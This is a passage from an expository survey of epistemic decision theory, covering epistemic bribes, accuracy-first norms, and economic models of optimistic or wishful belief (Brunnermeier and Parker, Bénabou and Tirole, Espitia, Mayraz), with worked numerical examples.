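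The formula is the same as the one for Charlie and her ten reports, but the causal rule kept Charlie from accepting the false belief because her colleague had already acted. The summerhouse children haven't yet decided what to do, and Emily's credence affects their decision. The causal rule therefore counts her credence's effect on whether they come out, just as the evidential rule does. The deliberational rule doesn't help, because Emily, like Alice and Bob, already knows the response function. All three rules require her to be certain that the child in front of her is not there.

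Greaves found this plainly wrong as an account of rational belief. As Konek and Levinstein read her, she concludes that epistemic rationality is not consequentialist, or at least that accuracy-first epistemology, the most popular consequentialist theory of it, fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by epistemic rationality. In such a theory, the value of the results determines what a person ought to believe, and that value is measured in purely epistemic terms such as accuracy.

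### Trades between beliefs

The worry is older than Greaves's example. Blackwell and Drucker cite Roderick Firth and Selim Berker as well as Greaves on epistemic bribes, and they give a more realistic case. Clara is an atheist scientist who wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only Christians. She knows she couldn't fool its staff by pretending. She has thought hard about the question and thinks the evidence strongly favours atheism. But she also knows that if she became a Christian, she would get the grant, and her research would then give her many more accurate beliefs than she has now. A theory that adds up accuracy over all her beliefs seems to require her to convert.

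The title of Berker's 2013 paper, "Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions", recalls a common objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons when it lets gains to some people make up for a loss to another. Similarly, Clara's future discoveries are irrelevant to whether God exists. They would be truths about other matters, so she can't defend her belief in God by listing them.

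Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes another of Berker's examples, which involves only one proposition. A patient has evidence that 80% of people with her illness do not recover, but believing that she will recover would make her recover. Intuitively, she is not epistemically required to believe it. The example is aimed at theories such as reliabilism, which assess a belief by how well the way it was formed leads to truth, whether or not the believer knows how well it does so. If the patient doesn't know that confidence cures people, her evidence supports a credence of about 0.2. If she does know, she has more evidence than the statistic, and the example becomes much like the singer's audition.

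Emily does know what effects her credence will have, so missing information can't explain her case. Forbidding trades between propositions would give the right answer about her, but it would not fix the accuracy rules in general. The student with the exam has a credence in only one proposition, so she makes no trade, yet those rules still require her to be certain of failing, because failure would then be easier to predict. In both cases, the rules reward a credence for changing the facts.

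### The shopper and the detective

Konek and Levinstein try to remove that reward while keeping accuracy as the only thing of epistemic value. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in the shop, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the notes. Actions are good if they make the world fit what someone wants, as with the list, while beliefs are good if they fit the world, as with the notes.

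They turn this into two formulas. The value of an action in a possible world depends on how good that world is and on how much the action helps to bring it about. Let p(w) be the agent's credence in world w, and let p_A(w) be how likely she thinks w would be if she did A. The value of A in w is then

[p_A(w)/p(w)] · u(w),

where u(w) is the utility of w. For example, an action that would raise the probability of a world worth 10 from 0.3 to 0.4 has a value there of about 13.3. To get an overall estimate, the agent weights each of these values by p(w), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of p_A(w) · u(w). This is causal decision theory. The value of a credal state in w, by contrast, is just its accuracy there. It has no factor for what the state helped to bring about, so the estimate uses the plain credences p(w).

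The two formulas give different results for Emily. Suppose she has taken the bribe, so she has credence 0 in the child she sees and 1 in each of the other ten. Her penalty is 1. Given that all eleven children are going to be there, a state with credence 1 in every one of them would have a penalty of 0, so she ought to regard that state as better than her own. But she also has reason not to adopt it, because the other ten children would then be only 50% likely to come out, and her expected penalty would rise to 5.

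Konek and Levinstein hold that the first of these preferences makes Emily epistemically irrational. They ignore her total penalty and consider only whether she could reduce it with the facts held fixed. The part she could avoid is (1 − y)², the penalty in the second row of the table, which is zero only if she is certain of the child. She should therefore have credence 1 in that child and 1/2 in each of the others. This is also her only fixed point and the only set of credences that FixDT would allow her.

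One objection is that the theory gives Emily two incompatible recommendations. Konek and Levinstein agree that it does, but say that only the recommendation about states concerns epistemic rationality. They compare her to someone whose evidence shows that their partner is cheating, but who might be better off making themselves believe otherwise. Such conflicts are familiar, and nobody infers from them that the evidence is unclear. Emily's case is less familiar because her practical goal is accuracy.

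A harder objection, which they credit to Carr, is that accuracy was supposed to explain why people should obey epistemic norms, but a norm that requires Emily to accept a penalty of 2.5 when she could have had 1 doesn't look like a good means to accuracy. They reply with an analogy about presents. If all that matters is that your partner wants what you give her, you could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Choosing a present to suit what she already wants will probably produce a worse match, but it is the right way to get one. On this view, epistemic norms are a means to the right kind of accuracy, which people get by fitting their credences to the world.

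The analogy is persuasive about the pill, but it also shows how much the original claim has changed. Someone who thinks the socks are a bad present cares about more than whether presents match desires. Similarly, "accuracy obtained by fitting one's beliefs to the world" is a narrower goal than accuracy, and an evidentialist may suspect that it is the same thing as respect for evidence.

### What Emily knows about the chances

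The state test also gives no grounds for criticizing Emily unless a special principle is added. If she has credence 0 in the child she sees and 1 in the others, then by her own credences she is right about everything and her expected penalty is 0, so she has no reason to prefer another state.

Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle they call Deference to Chance. If a person's credences lead her to expect one penalty for a credal state, but she is certain that the objective chances give a different figure, she should use the figure from the chances. They assume that Emily can tell what her own credences are, so she knows the chance that each of the ten other children will come out. Her evidence also tells her that the chance of a child being in front of her is 1. By those chances, her state has a penalty of 1 and certainty about all eleven children has a penalty of 0.

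They defend the principle by pointing out that all the chance functions compatible with her evidence agree on the second figure. According to all of them, replacing her estimate with that figure makes her estimates more accurate. The argument resembles Pettigrew's for the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match known chances. Emily has already broken that rule, since she is certain that the chance of the child is 1 but has credence 0 in the child. Deference to Chance covers how she should judge her state after breaking it.

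Konek and Levinstein concede in a footnote that the principle gives the wrong answer if the bribe is for being wrong about the chances themselves. Suppose the children are certain to come out if Emily has credence 0 that the child she sees is there and is certain that the chance of that child being there is 0. Otherwise, each has an even chance of coming out. Taking this bribe gives her two false beliefs and a total penalty of 2, which is still better than the 2.5 from refusing it. Her credences then match what she thinks the chances are, so under Deference to Chance she counts her state as perfectly accurate.

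They answer that they meant the principle to cover only the cases under discussion. They could still call this Emily irrational, because their definition also applies to people who ought, given their evidence, to prefer another state. She can see the child, so presumably she ought to. But that verdict would rest on her having ignored her evidence, as Clifford would have said, and no longer on the calculation of accuracy. As with Alice's hypnotist, the difficulty is that a person who corrupts enough of her own opinions has none left that could show her the mistake.

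### Two ways to calculate expected accuracy

Carr thinks the problem starts with the standard calculation itself. Her main example, Handstand, has the same response function as Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt can stop you from doing a handstand, and that your chance of success will equal your credence in it. If your credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claims being true, was 0.5 before you heard them, conditionalisation requires you to adopt a credence of 0.5.

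The standard calculation gives the same answer. If you weight the outcomes by your credence of 0.5, the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for credence 0.5 and 0.5 for credence 1. But you know that if you adopted credence 1, you would succeed and your penalty would be 0, so the expected penalty for credence 1 should be 0, not 0.5. Carr concludes that the standard calculation can't be measuring the expected accuracy of your credences. It includes possibilities in which you are certain of success but fail, and you know that those can't happen. It instead measures how close a mathematical function is to the truth, including in worlds where nobody has the credences that the function describes.

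This leaves epistemologists with a dilemma. They can calculate expected accuracy as Greaves does, taking into account what the world is like if a person adopts the credences. They can then say that rational belief aims at truth, but they must give up conditionalisation in Handstand, where only credences of 0 and 1 have the lowest expected penalty. Michael Caie has argued that they must sometimes give up probabilism too. Alternatively, they can keep the standard calculation, which supports both conditionalisation and probabilism. But then they can't justify that calculation by saying it brings people closer to the truth, because in Handstand it leads people to accept a penalty they could certainly have avoided.

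Carr prefers the second option, since she thinks evidence can support a middling credence in Handstand. You might have learned, from watching yourself in similar situations or from a neuroscientist's scan of your brain, that you are the kind of person who stays unsure. What the teacher told you also supports success no more than failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between. These are good reasons to permit a credence of 0.5, but they don't explain why the standard calculation is a good guide to what the evidence supports. Carr says the calculation needs its own defence, which she doesn't claim to have.

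She does rule out one defence of the standard rules, which is that they condemn only credences that do worse as a matter of pure logic, so rejecting them would mean rejecting logic. Suppose you have credence 0.5 that tomorrow you will have some particular credence in rain. Tomorrow you could be certain that you have it, certain that you don't, or undecided. The standard calculation, made today, gives an expected penalty of 0.5 for either kind of certainty and 0.25 for indecision, so it favours indecision. Yet logically, a person who is right about her own credence is more accurate than one who is otherwise the same but undecided about it. Logical necessity therefore can't be what separates the standard rules from Greaves's.

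### The pill and the handstand

Carr reports a different defence of accuracy that Joyce gave in a 2013 talk. Causal decision theorists would advise Mary, before the predictor fills the boxes, to take a pill that makes her choose only box A. They would still call her irrational when she later leaves the dollar in box B. Similarly, one might advise a person to adopt certain credences and still criticise the state she ends up in. Joyce used this distinction to explain cases like Caie's, in which the most accurate credences available are incoherent. It applies equally well to Emily, who would be well advised to take the bribe and would be irrational afterwards.

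Carr objects that this can't explain Handstand. Taking a pill and taking a box are separate acts, so a theory may approve of one and condemn the other. But there is nothing wrong with being certain that you will do a handstand when your certainty guarantees it. So if you make a mistake, it must be departing from conditionalisation to become certain. A theory that recommends this change because it promotes accuracy, and condemns it for breaking the rule about changing credences, both recommends and condemns the same thing.

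Konek and Levinstein's version avoids the contradiction because they treat the change as an act and leave it to practical reason. But this leaves them with little to say about changes of credence. Their test permits every credence in Handstand, as it does in Leap, so it can't explain why someone with a conditional credence of 0.5 should end up at 0.5 and not jump to 0.9. Carr makes this complaint about a similar proposal to score credences by their distance from the chance instead of from the truth.

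Carr gives another example against that proposal. Suppose the chance will turn out 0.5 higher or lower than whatever credence you adopt, unless you adopt 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. Only 0.79 matches the chance it produces, but Carr denies that your evidence supports that number. Konek and Levinstein's test also selects 0.79. They can reply that once you have credence 0.79 and know it, your evidence supports it perfectly. Both claims can be true, because Carr's is about your evidence before you adopt a credence, and their test applies to your evidence afterwards. Velleman and his critics disagreed about Laila over the same question of timing.

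Joyce has also appealed to ratifiability, the requirement that an option should still look best to someone who has decided on it. Suppose Emily has decided to deny that the child is there. Whether her decision is ratifiable depends on what she holds constant. If she takes account of how the other ten children would react if she believed her eyes instead, she expects a penalty of 1 for denial and 2.5 for belief, so her decision is ratifiable. If she takes it as settled that all ten will come out, being certain of all eleven children has a penalty of 0, so her decision is not ratifiable. Ratifiability therefore gives the intuitive verdict only after someone has argued for holding the children's behaviour constant, and the distinction between acts and states was meant to provide that argument.

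### Taking the bribe

Another response is to accept what the rules recommend. Taken at face value, Pettigrew's account of rational belief as a hypothetical choice implies that Emily should deny that she sees the child. Someone who accepts this can point out that the intuition against it comes from ordinary life, where children can't read minds and denying what is in plain view nearly always makes people less accurate. But Clara's case requires only a grant committee that is good at spotting insincerity, and the intuition that her evidence still favours atheism is just as strong.

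Blackwell and Drucker would accept that epistemic decision theory recommends taking the bribe, but deny that this has any bearing on what Clara ought to believe. In their view, epistemic decision theory is to epistemology as ordinary decision theory is to ethics. A serial killer can use decision theory to work out how best to achieve his aims, and nobody counts this against the theory, because ruling out his aims is a job for ethics. Likewise, Clara can use epistemic decision theory to work out that converting would get her more of the accuracy she wants, even though, according to the true theory of epistemology, she ought not to believe in God on her evidence.

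Blackwell and Drucker largely agree with Konek and Levinstein that taking the bribe serves a person's goals but is epistemically irrational. They differ on why it is irrational. Konek and Levinstein try to derive this from accuracy, which requires the direction of fit, the special principle about chances and a restriction on where that principle applies. Blackwell and Drucker need none of these, but they have to look outside epistemic decision theory for a reason to obey evidential norms. They accept that the same is true of probabilism, which they don't reject but think philosophers should defend in some other way.

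## Weighing a pleasant belief against the mistakes it causes

Emily is bribed with accurate beliefs about other things, but most people who are tempted to believe something without good evidence want something simpler, such as peace of mind. Economists model this temptation by including beliefs in the utility function. A hopeful belief then adds utility because it is pleasant to hold and reduces utility by leading to bad decisions, so one can ask which belief gives the most utility overall.

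### Feelings about the future

In standard expected utility theory, a person's prospects don't affect how she feels while she waits. Gollier and Muermann (2009), in *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, remark that the theory treats decision makers as if they were made of stone. But people look forward to holidays and lie awake before medical results. Anticipatory utility includes both the pleasure and the distress of waiting, and the idea goes back at least to Hume and Bentham.

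In an early formal model that George Akerlof and William Dickens published in 1982, workers choose whether to enter a dangerous industry. Fear is unpleasant, so a worker who has taken a dangerous job gains by persuading herself that it is safe, but she may then fail to use safety equipment. The workers foresee this when they choose an industry.

*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to include what people feel before uncertainty is resolved. Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can make people inconsistent over time, so someone may later reject a plan she once thought best. As Gollier and Muermann explain, people in this model don't choose their beliefs directly, although their actions influence what they believe.

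### Optimal expectations

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents the most developed theory in which beliefs are chosen for pleasure. The first stage sets the agent's credences at whatever values maximise her well-being, which Brunnermeier and Parker define as the average, over her whole life, of how well off she feels at each moment. In the second stage, she takes those credences as given and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, as in ordinary decision theory.

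The simplest case has two periods. She acts in the first and receives the result in the second. Let p be the true probabilities of the possible states s, let q be her chosen credences, and let a(q) be the action that looks best to someone with credences q. If u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, her well-being is

W(q) = ½ Σ q(s) · u(a(q), s) + ½ Σ p(s) · u(a(q), s).

The first half is the utility she anticipates in period one. The second half is the utility she will get on average in period two, and it uses the true probabilities because her credences don't affect which state occurs. But q also determines her action, so she can't enjoy expecting to be rich next year while saving as though she will be poor.

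The theory requires only that q obey the usual rules for probabilities and that the agent not believe in anything impossible. Someone who owns a lottery ticket may be sure that it will win, but someone without a ticket can't expect to win. The agent chooses her credences once and then conditionalises on whatever she learns. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore describe their proposal as a theory of priors, which picks out the prior that will make her life go best.

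The true chance is p whatever she believes, so FixDT would require her credence to be p. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent nearly always does better with a credence other than p.

To see why, suppose she starts with accurate credences and raises her credence in a good outcome by a small amount e, at the expense of a bad one. Her anticipated utility rises by about e times the difference in utility between the two outcomes. Her action also changes slightly, but because she was already choosing the best one available, a small change loses little realised utility, roughly in proportion to e². If she halves the bias, she halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. A sufficiently small bias is therefore worth having whenever she prefers one outcome to the other, and she should increase it until any further increase would lose as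 much realised utility as it adds in anticipated utility.

### An even-money bet

The following example is not Brunnermeier and Parker's, but the arithmetic applies their two-period formula. A gambler may stake any share of her wealth at even money on an event whose true chance is 0.6. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, which starts at 1, so expected utility is the same as expected log growth. If her credence in winning is q, the stake that looks best to her is 2q − 1. Her wealth becomes 2q if she wins and 2(1 − q) if she loses, which gives:

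- anticipated growth: q ln 2q + (1 − q) ln 2(1 − q)
- realised growth, on average: 0.6 ln 2q + 0.4 ln 2(1 − q)

| Credence in winning | Stake | Anticipated growth | Realised growth | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.082 | −0.002 | 0.040 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.193 | −0.085 | 0.054 |
| 0.824 | 65% | 0.228 | −0.118 | 0.055 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.368 | −0.291 | 0.038 |
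| 0.95 | 90% | 0.495 | −0.536 | −0.021 |

As q rises, anticipated growth increases at the rate ln(q/(1 − q)), which is the difference in utility between winning and losing. Realised growth falls at the rate (q − 0.6)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero at q = 0.6. The optimal belief is a credence of about 0.824, where the two rates are equal.

A small bias does less harm than the table suggests. Raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.0043 to anticipated growth and takes only 0.0002 from realised growth. A bias of 0.10 brings about 15 times as much pleasure as a bias of 0.01, but it reduces realised growth by about 108 times as much.

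The optimal bias is nevertheless large. With accurate beliefs, the gambler would stake 20% of her wealth, and the bet would be worth as much to her as a certain gain of 2%. With the optimal belief, she stakes 65%. She looks forward to the bet as if it were a certain gain of 26%, but on average it is as bad for her as a certain loss of 11%. This belief is optimal in the theory because the pleasure of anticipation counts as much as the result.

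The best credence depends heavily on the weights. If anticipation gets one fifth of the total weight instead of half, the best credence is only 0.631. She then stakes 26%, and realised growth falls from 0.020 to 0.018. Brunnermeier and Parker used a weighted average in an earlier version of their paper. A longer wait for the result is presumably a reason to give anticipation more weight, but the theory gives no way to measure how much.

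The optimal belief can also be very sensitive to the facts. If the true chance is exactly 0.5, the gambler should believe it is 0.5 and not bet. If it is 0.51, she should believe it is about 0.65 and stake 31% of her wealth, whereas someone with an accurate belief would stake 2%.

### Long shots, disagreement and saving

Brunnermeier and Parker prove a general version of the gambler's result for an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one. Whether an accurate investor would buy the risky asset or bet against it, an investor with optimal expectations either does the same on a larger scale or does the opposite.

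She may buy an asset that loses money on average if it resembles a lottery ticket, with a small loss most of the time and a rare large win. Buying it leaves her more room for optimism than betting against it, because the jackpot she would fear if she bet against it is already very unlikely. Brunnermeier and Parker cite evidence from racetracks, where bets at longer odds bring lower average returns.

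The theory also predicts disagreement between people who have the same tastes and the same information. In one of their examples, an asset pays 1.2 with chance 0.75 and 0.4 with chance 0.25, so its average payoff is 1. Accurate investors would price it at 1, and none of them would hold any. With optimal expectations, the price falls to 0.986 and the investors form two groups:

| Share of investors | Credence in the high payoff | Position, as a share of wealth |
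|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.82 | Buy, 19% |
| 22% | 0.38 | Bet against, 67% |

Nobody has the correct credence of 0.75. Both beliefs bring the same well-being, so the theory determines how many people have each belief but not which people have it. All of these investors take risks they could have avoided completely.

In another application, a person with an uncertain income decides how much to save each year. Under the paper's quadratic utility function, her best belief is that her future income is certain and higher than its true average. She therefore spends too much when young. Suppose she lives for two periods, with no interest, discounting or pleasure from memories. Since she expects to keep up her present standard of living, spending more today also gives her more to look forward to. Her well-being is then proportional to 2u(c₁) + u(c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are her spending in the first and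 second periods. Someone with accurate beliefs would give u(c₁) and u(c₂) equal weight.

Her income is usually lower than she expected, so on average she has to cut her spending as she gets older. She conditionalises on each disappointment but thinks she was just unlucky. This solution assumes that she could possibly earn the income she needs to expect, and one would have to check this in each case.

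Her optimism is weaker where mistakes are more serious. At any given age, her spending approaches the accurate level as her remaining life gets longer. Suppose someone offers to exchange all her future income for a fixed sum equal to its true average value. If her income is fairly safe, her best belief is an optimistic one that leads her to refuse, but if it is very risky, she is better off with a realistic belief that leads her to accept the offer as insurance. The offer can make her less happy at the start of her life, because without it she would have no reason to think about the risks.

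Brunnermeier and Parker (2003) apply the theory to procrastination in slides for an earlier version of *Optimal Expectations*. People enjoy thinking that a job will be easy tomorrow, so they put it off, and the next day they put it off again.

### Confidence as a motive and a signal

Optimists in the saving model save too little, but Puri and Robinson found that optimists in American survey data work and save more than other people (cited in Bénabou and Tirole's *Mindful Economics*, 2016). One possible reason is that confidence motivates people. Brunnermeier and Parker's main model excludes this benefit because an agent with accurate beliefs already does what is best for her, so any change in behaviour caused by a false belief is a loss. Bénabou and Tirole consider people who would not do what is best for them even with accurate beliefs.

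Suppose a project requires effort worth 4 and pays 10 if it succeeds, and a student who makes the effort has a 0.5 chance of success. A week beforehand, she values the project at 5 − 4 = 1 and wants to do it. On the day, the effort is immediate but the reward is still distant, and she gives the reward only 70% of its earlier weight. The expected reward now seems worth 3.5, which is less than the effort, so she gives up. She would have kept working if her credence in success had been above 4/7, or about 0.57.

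James's singer also benefits from confidence, but her confidence improves her chances enough to be accurate, while the student's chance of success if she tries is still 0.5. The student therefore needs a false belief to make her do something she has good reason to do. Bénabou and Tirole compare her earlier self to a parent who tells a child that homework always pays. But the false belief will also sometimes lead her to attempt things she shouldn't. If her real chance were 0.35 and she had talked herself into believing it was 0.6, she would go ahead and lose 0.5 on average.

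Someone who is convinced of her own talent or honesty is also better at convincing others of it, and Robert Trivers and William von Hippel suggest that people evolved the ability to deceive themselves for this reason.

Neither motive always favours optimism. If talent can replace effort, a student who thinks she is talented may not bother to practise. She will be better motivated if she puts her past successes down to luck and expects the next exam to be harder.

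In Bénabou and Tirole's framework, people protect useful or pleasant beliefs mainly by handling good and bad news differently. They may avoid a medical test, for example, or forget a worrying result. But this may not help people who know they do it. Suppose that a patient's news is good with chance 0.6, and that she misremembers bad news as good half the time. She will remember good news in 80% of cases, but if she knows she does this, her credence that the news really was good will be only 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With an accurate memory, she would have had credence 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Her average credence is 0.6 either way. If her pleasure is proportional to her credence, she has gained nothing on average, and she still suffers from any bad decisions that result. Bénabou and Tirole call this kind of outcome a self-trap. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid it by assuming that the agent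 is unaware that her beliefs may be biased.

Self-deception can also spread through a group. Suppose a company's main project is failing, and colleagues who refuse to see this will keep spending money on it. Their denial makes the truth worse for everyone, so each person has a stronger motive to deny it too. On this account, denial spreads when it is harmful, but when it does some good, the truth becomes easier to face and others have less reason to deny it. Bénabou and Tirole illustrate the harmful case with the official investigations of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* shuttle disasters, which described managers reinterpreting signs of danger as normal.

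### Choosing someone else's confidence

An organisation may want an employee to have inaccurate beliefs even if it doesn't care how he feels. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, studies an employee who sees a private signal and makes a decision for an employer with different preferences. The two agree on how common each situation is and how often each signal occurs. The employer chooses how strongly the employee thinks a signal indicates a situation, which Espitia calls belief design. In practice, this would mean hiring a candidate who already thinks that way.

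In one of Espitia's applications, a chief executive hires a manager to set a subordinate's reward. With some invented figures, suppose that performance is equally likely to be good or poor, and that the manager's impression of it is right 80% of the time. The executive wants to pay $10,000 for good performance and nothing for poor performance. The manager agrees about good performance but hates to be harsh, and would pay $2,500 for poor performance. Each prefers to pay the average of these amounts, weighted by how likely good and poor performance are given the impression:

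| | Poor impression | Good impression |
|---|---|---|
| What the executive wants | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Manager who trusts the impression 80% | $4,000 | $8,500 |
| Manager who trusts the impression 90% | $3,250 | $9,250 |

The calibrated manager overpays by $2,000 in one case and $500 in the other, while the overconfident manager overpays by $1,250 in both. The averages are equal because the managers agree about how common good performance is. But the executive's loss grows with the square of the error, so she prefers two moderate errors to a large one and a small one. In units of $1,000, the average squared overpayment is 2.125 with the calibrated manager and about 1.56 with the overconfident one. The best level of confidence here is exactly 90%.

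Espitia finds that, when there are two possible situations, the employer should hire an overconfident employee if the employee's preferred action varies less between them than the employer's does. If it varies more, she should hire an underconfident one. For example, a nuclear plant's risk manager may agree with the director about serious dangers but do too little when an accident is unlikely. Being underconfident in his instruments would lead him to take more precautions on quiet days. A well-calibrated employee is best only if the disagreement is the same in both situations.

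The employer could also pay the employee a bonus to choose better actions. Espitia shows that, if the average disagreement isn't too large, this doesn't change which beliefs the employer should look for, and an employee with those beliefs receives the same bonus whatever he observes. A calibrated employee's bonus, by contrast, generally has to depend on his decision. If the employer would want someone so underconfident that he hardly used his information, she is better off making the decision herself.

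### Who does the choosing?

Espitia's answer to this question is straightforward because the person who chooses is not the one who holds the belief. Alice's sister was in the same position as the executive. Espitia also assumes that candidates learn nothing from being hired. If the manager realised that the executive had picked him for his overconfidence, he could correct for it, and she would again have a calibrated manager.

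Brunnermeier and Parker's gambler has no employer to set her credence. Whatever sets it at 0.824 must take account of the true chance of 0.6, but if she knew that chance herself, she would stake 20%. Brunnermeier and Parker say that the process is unconscious and hard-wired. They suggest that people start with optimistic beliefs and then use scarce mental effort to restrain them, making more effort when more is at stake. This fits the common experience of becoming less sure of meeting a deadline when someone asks for a firm promise. But deciding how much effort a problem deserves already requires some idea of the real risks.

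Brunnermeier and Parker's 2003 slides offer three answers. One is that people behave as if they had chosen the best beliefs, and that economists should judge the theory by its predictions. That may be enough for predicting share prices, but it doesn't show that anyone should choose beliefs this way. Another answer is evolution, since happier people may be healthier or find partners more easily. But natural selection favours beliefs that help people have surviving descendants, which needn't be the ones that maximise average happiness. If the gambler made ten bets with her optimal belief and won six, she would have about 31% of her wealth left, whereas with accurate beliefs she would have gained 22%. Brunnermeier and Parker conjecture that someone who faced the same problem repeatedly would have more accurate beliefs, and they add that many economic environments reward people who take risks.

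The remaining answer is that parents choose their children's beliefs, because they want their children's lives to go well. This is the most literal reading of the theory, and parents do encourage hope. But a parent can only shape a child's general outlook, whereas the theory requires a separate best belief for each problem the child will face.

### Why not believe without limit?

In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, only the harm done by bad decisions limits optimism. The gambler shouldn't be certain of winning, because she would then stake everything and risk ruin. But if somebody else has already staked 20% of her wealth for her, certainty does no harm. Her anticipated growth is then ln 1.2, or 0.182, while her realised growth is still 0.020. The average is 0.101, compared with at most 0.055 when she chose her own stake. By the same reasoning, a patient who can only wait for a test result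 should be sure that it will be good, even if there is a 95% chance that it will be bad. Gollier and Muermann object to the theory's implications that someone with no decision to make should be certain of the best possible outcome, and that people may prefer to have fewer options.

One response is to restrict which beliefs are available. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest adding a penalty for beliefs that are far from the truth, or letting a person distort only her view of her own ability. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) applies a similar restriction to games by giving each player a set of permitted beliefs about random influences on the payoffs, from which the player selects an optimistic one. If each set contains only one belief, the model becomes a standard model of players who choose with some randomness. Restrictions like these prevent absurd beliefs, but much of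 the answer then depends on which restriction the modeller chooses.

Gollier and Muermann think disappointment is a more natural limit. An employee who receives a $5,000 bonus is happier if she expected nothing than if she expected $10,000. In their model, the utility of a result therefore falls as the expected payoff rises. Optimism makes the wait more enjoyable and the result less so, and the best expectation balances the two. The patient waiting for her test now has a reason to restrain her hopes even though she has no decision to make. If anticipation had no weight, she should expect the worst, and the more weight it has, the more hopeful she should be. A longer wait gives her more time to enjoy her hopes, so she should lower them as the day of the result approaches.

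This model also predicts that people take fewer risks than standard theory implies. Gollier and Muermann count this in its favour, because many households own no shares, and the high average returns on shares already suggest that investors are more cautious than standard theory can easily explain. Systematic optimism would make that caution even harder to explain. This counts less against Brunnermeier and Parker's model than it seems to, because the investors in their example require a return 1.4% higher than accurate investors would, and some of them bet against the asset. Accounting for disappointment also doesn't fully determine which credences a person should choose. It determines how good a payoff they should expect, but many different sets of credences give the same expected payoff, and the model treats them all as equally good.

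## How a bonus for confidence distorts updating

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the gambler's optimism hurts her by leading her to bet badly. Suppose instead that someone receives a Brier penalty directly for inaccuracy and a bonus for confidence. Her decisions no longer matter, which makes it easier to see how the bonus affects her use of evidence.

### A small bonus

Take an invented example. A sales manager has to judge whether a client will renew a contract. Her opinion has no effect on the client, and her evidence supports p = 0.6. She pays the Brier penalty for her credence q, and her employer, who can somehow tell what she really thinks, pays her b times q whether or not the client renews. Her expected cost is

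(q − p)² + p(1 − p) − bq.

As q rises, the penalty grows at the rate 2(q − p) and the bonus at the rate b. The cost is lowest where these are equal, at

q = p + b/2.

With b = 0.2, her best credence is 0.7. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.02 to the bonus and only 0.01 to the penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper by itself, but the score plus the bonus is not. The bias is 0.1 whatever the evidence, as long as her credence stays below 1. If news raised p to 0.65, she would move to 0.75, and a colleague who knew about the bonus could subtract 0.1 to recover what her evidence supports.

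This calculation assumes that she goes on judging by 0.6 after adopting 0.7. But if 0.7 is really her credence, she will use it the next time she works out what to believe, and the formula will then recommend 0.8. After that it recommends 0.9 and then 1. She becomes certain of the renewal without learning anything new about the client:

| Credence | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
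| Expected cost, judged by that credence | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Expected cost, judged by the evidence | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Every step looks like an improvement to her, but only the first one is. A smaller bonus would just slow her down; with b = 0.02, she would need forty steps to reach certainty.

Under FixDT, she would have to stay at 0.6, her only fixed point, because the client doesn't react to her. Without that rule, she will stop at 0.7 if she goes back to her notes each time, but will keep raising her probability if she remembers only her latest opinion.

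The employer might instead pay a fixed bonus for any credence of 0.9 or above. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the expected penalty by 0.3² = 0.09, so the move is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 0.09. Suppose it is 0.1. The manager should then adopt 0.9 whenever her evidence supports a credence between about 0.584 and 0.9. If good news moves the credence her evidence supports from 0.58 to 0.59, her actual credence jumps from 0.58 to 0.9. Further news then doesn't change it unless the evidence leaves that range. The bonus gives her no reason to go above 0.9, since it doesn't increase with extra confidence. But if she judges by her current credence, she won't lower it when the employer cancels the bonus, because 0.9 now looks accurate to her.

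### A payoff that acts like evidence

The manager's formula has an odd feature. With b = 0.2, she should have credence 0.1 in a renewal that her evidence completely rules out. Economists usually avoid this by measuring the distance between a belief and the evidence differently. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) allows a whole family of statistical distances, and *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) uses a cost that makes large distortions very expensive. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single event is

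q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is infinite if q is positive and p is zero. Suppose that an event would make someone better off by v, that she enjoys anticipating it in proportion to her credence, and that she pays 1/θ times the divergence, so that a larger θ makes self-deception easier. Her best credence then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = e^(θv) · p/(1 − p).

Her wish multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, a credence of 0.01 becomes 0.02, 0.5 becomes 0.67, and 0.99 becomes 0.995. The bias in her credence is largest when the evidence is inconclusive.

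Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, arrives at this formula without supposing that anyone chooses her beliefs. Let p(s) be the credence a person would have in state s if she had no interest in which state was true, and let f(s) be her utility in that state. Her actual credence is proportional to

p(s) · e^(ψf(s)).

The number ψ is positive for optimists, negative for pessimists and zero for realists. The formula has the same structure as Bayes's rule, with the payoff in the place of evidence, as if an optimist thought that nature had picked the state to please her. Mayraz derives it from four assumptions:

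- Wishes don't change what a person is certain of.
- If two situations give her the same payoffs throughout some set of states, her relative credences within that set are the same in both.
- Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing.
- Small changes in payoffs have small effects.

If there are at least three possible events, no other formula satisfies all four.

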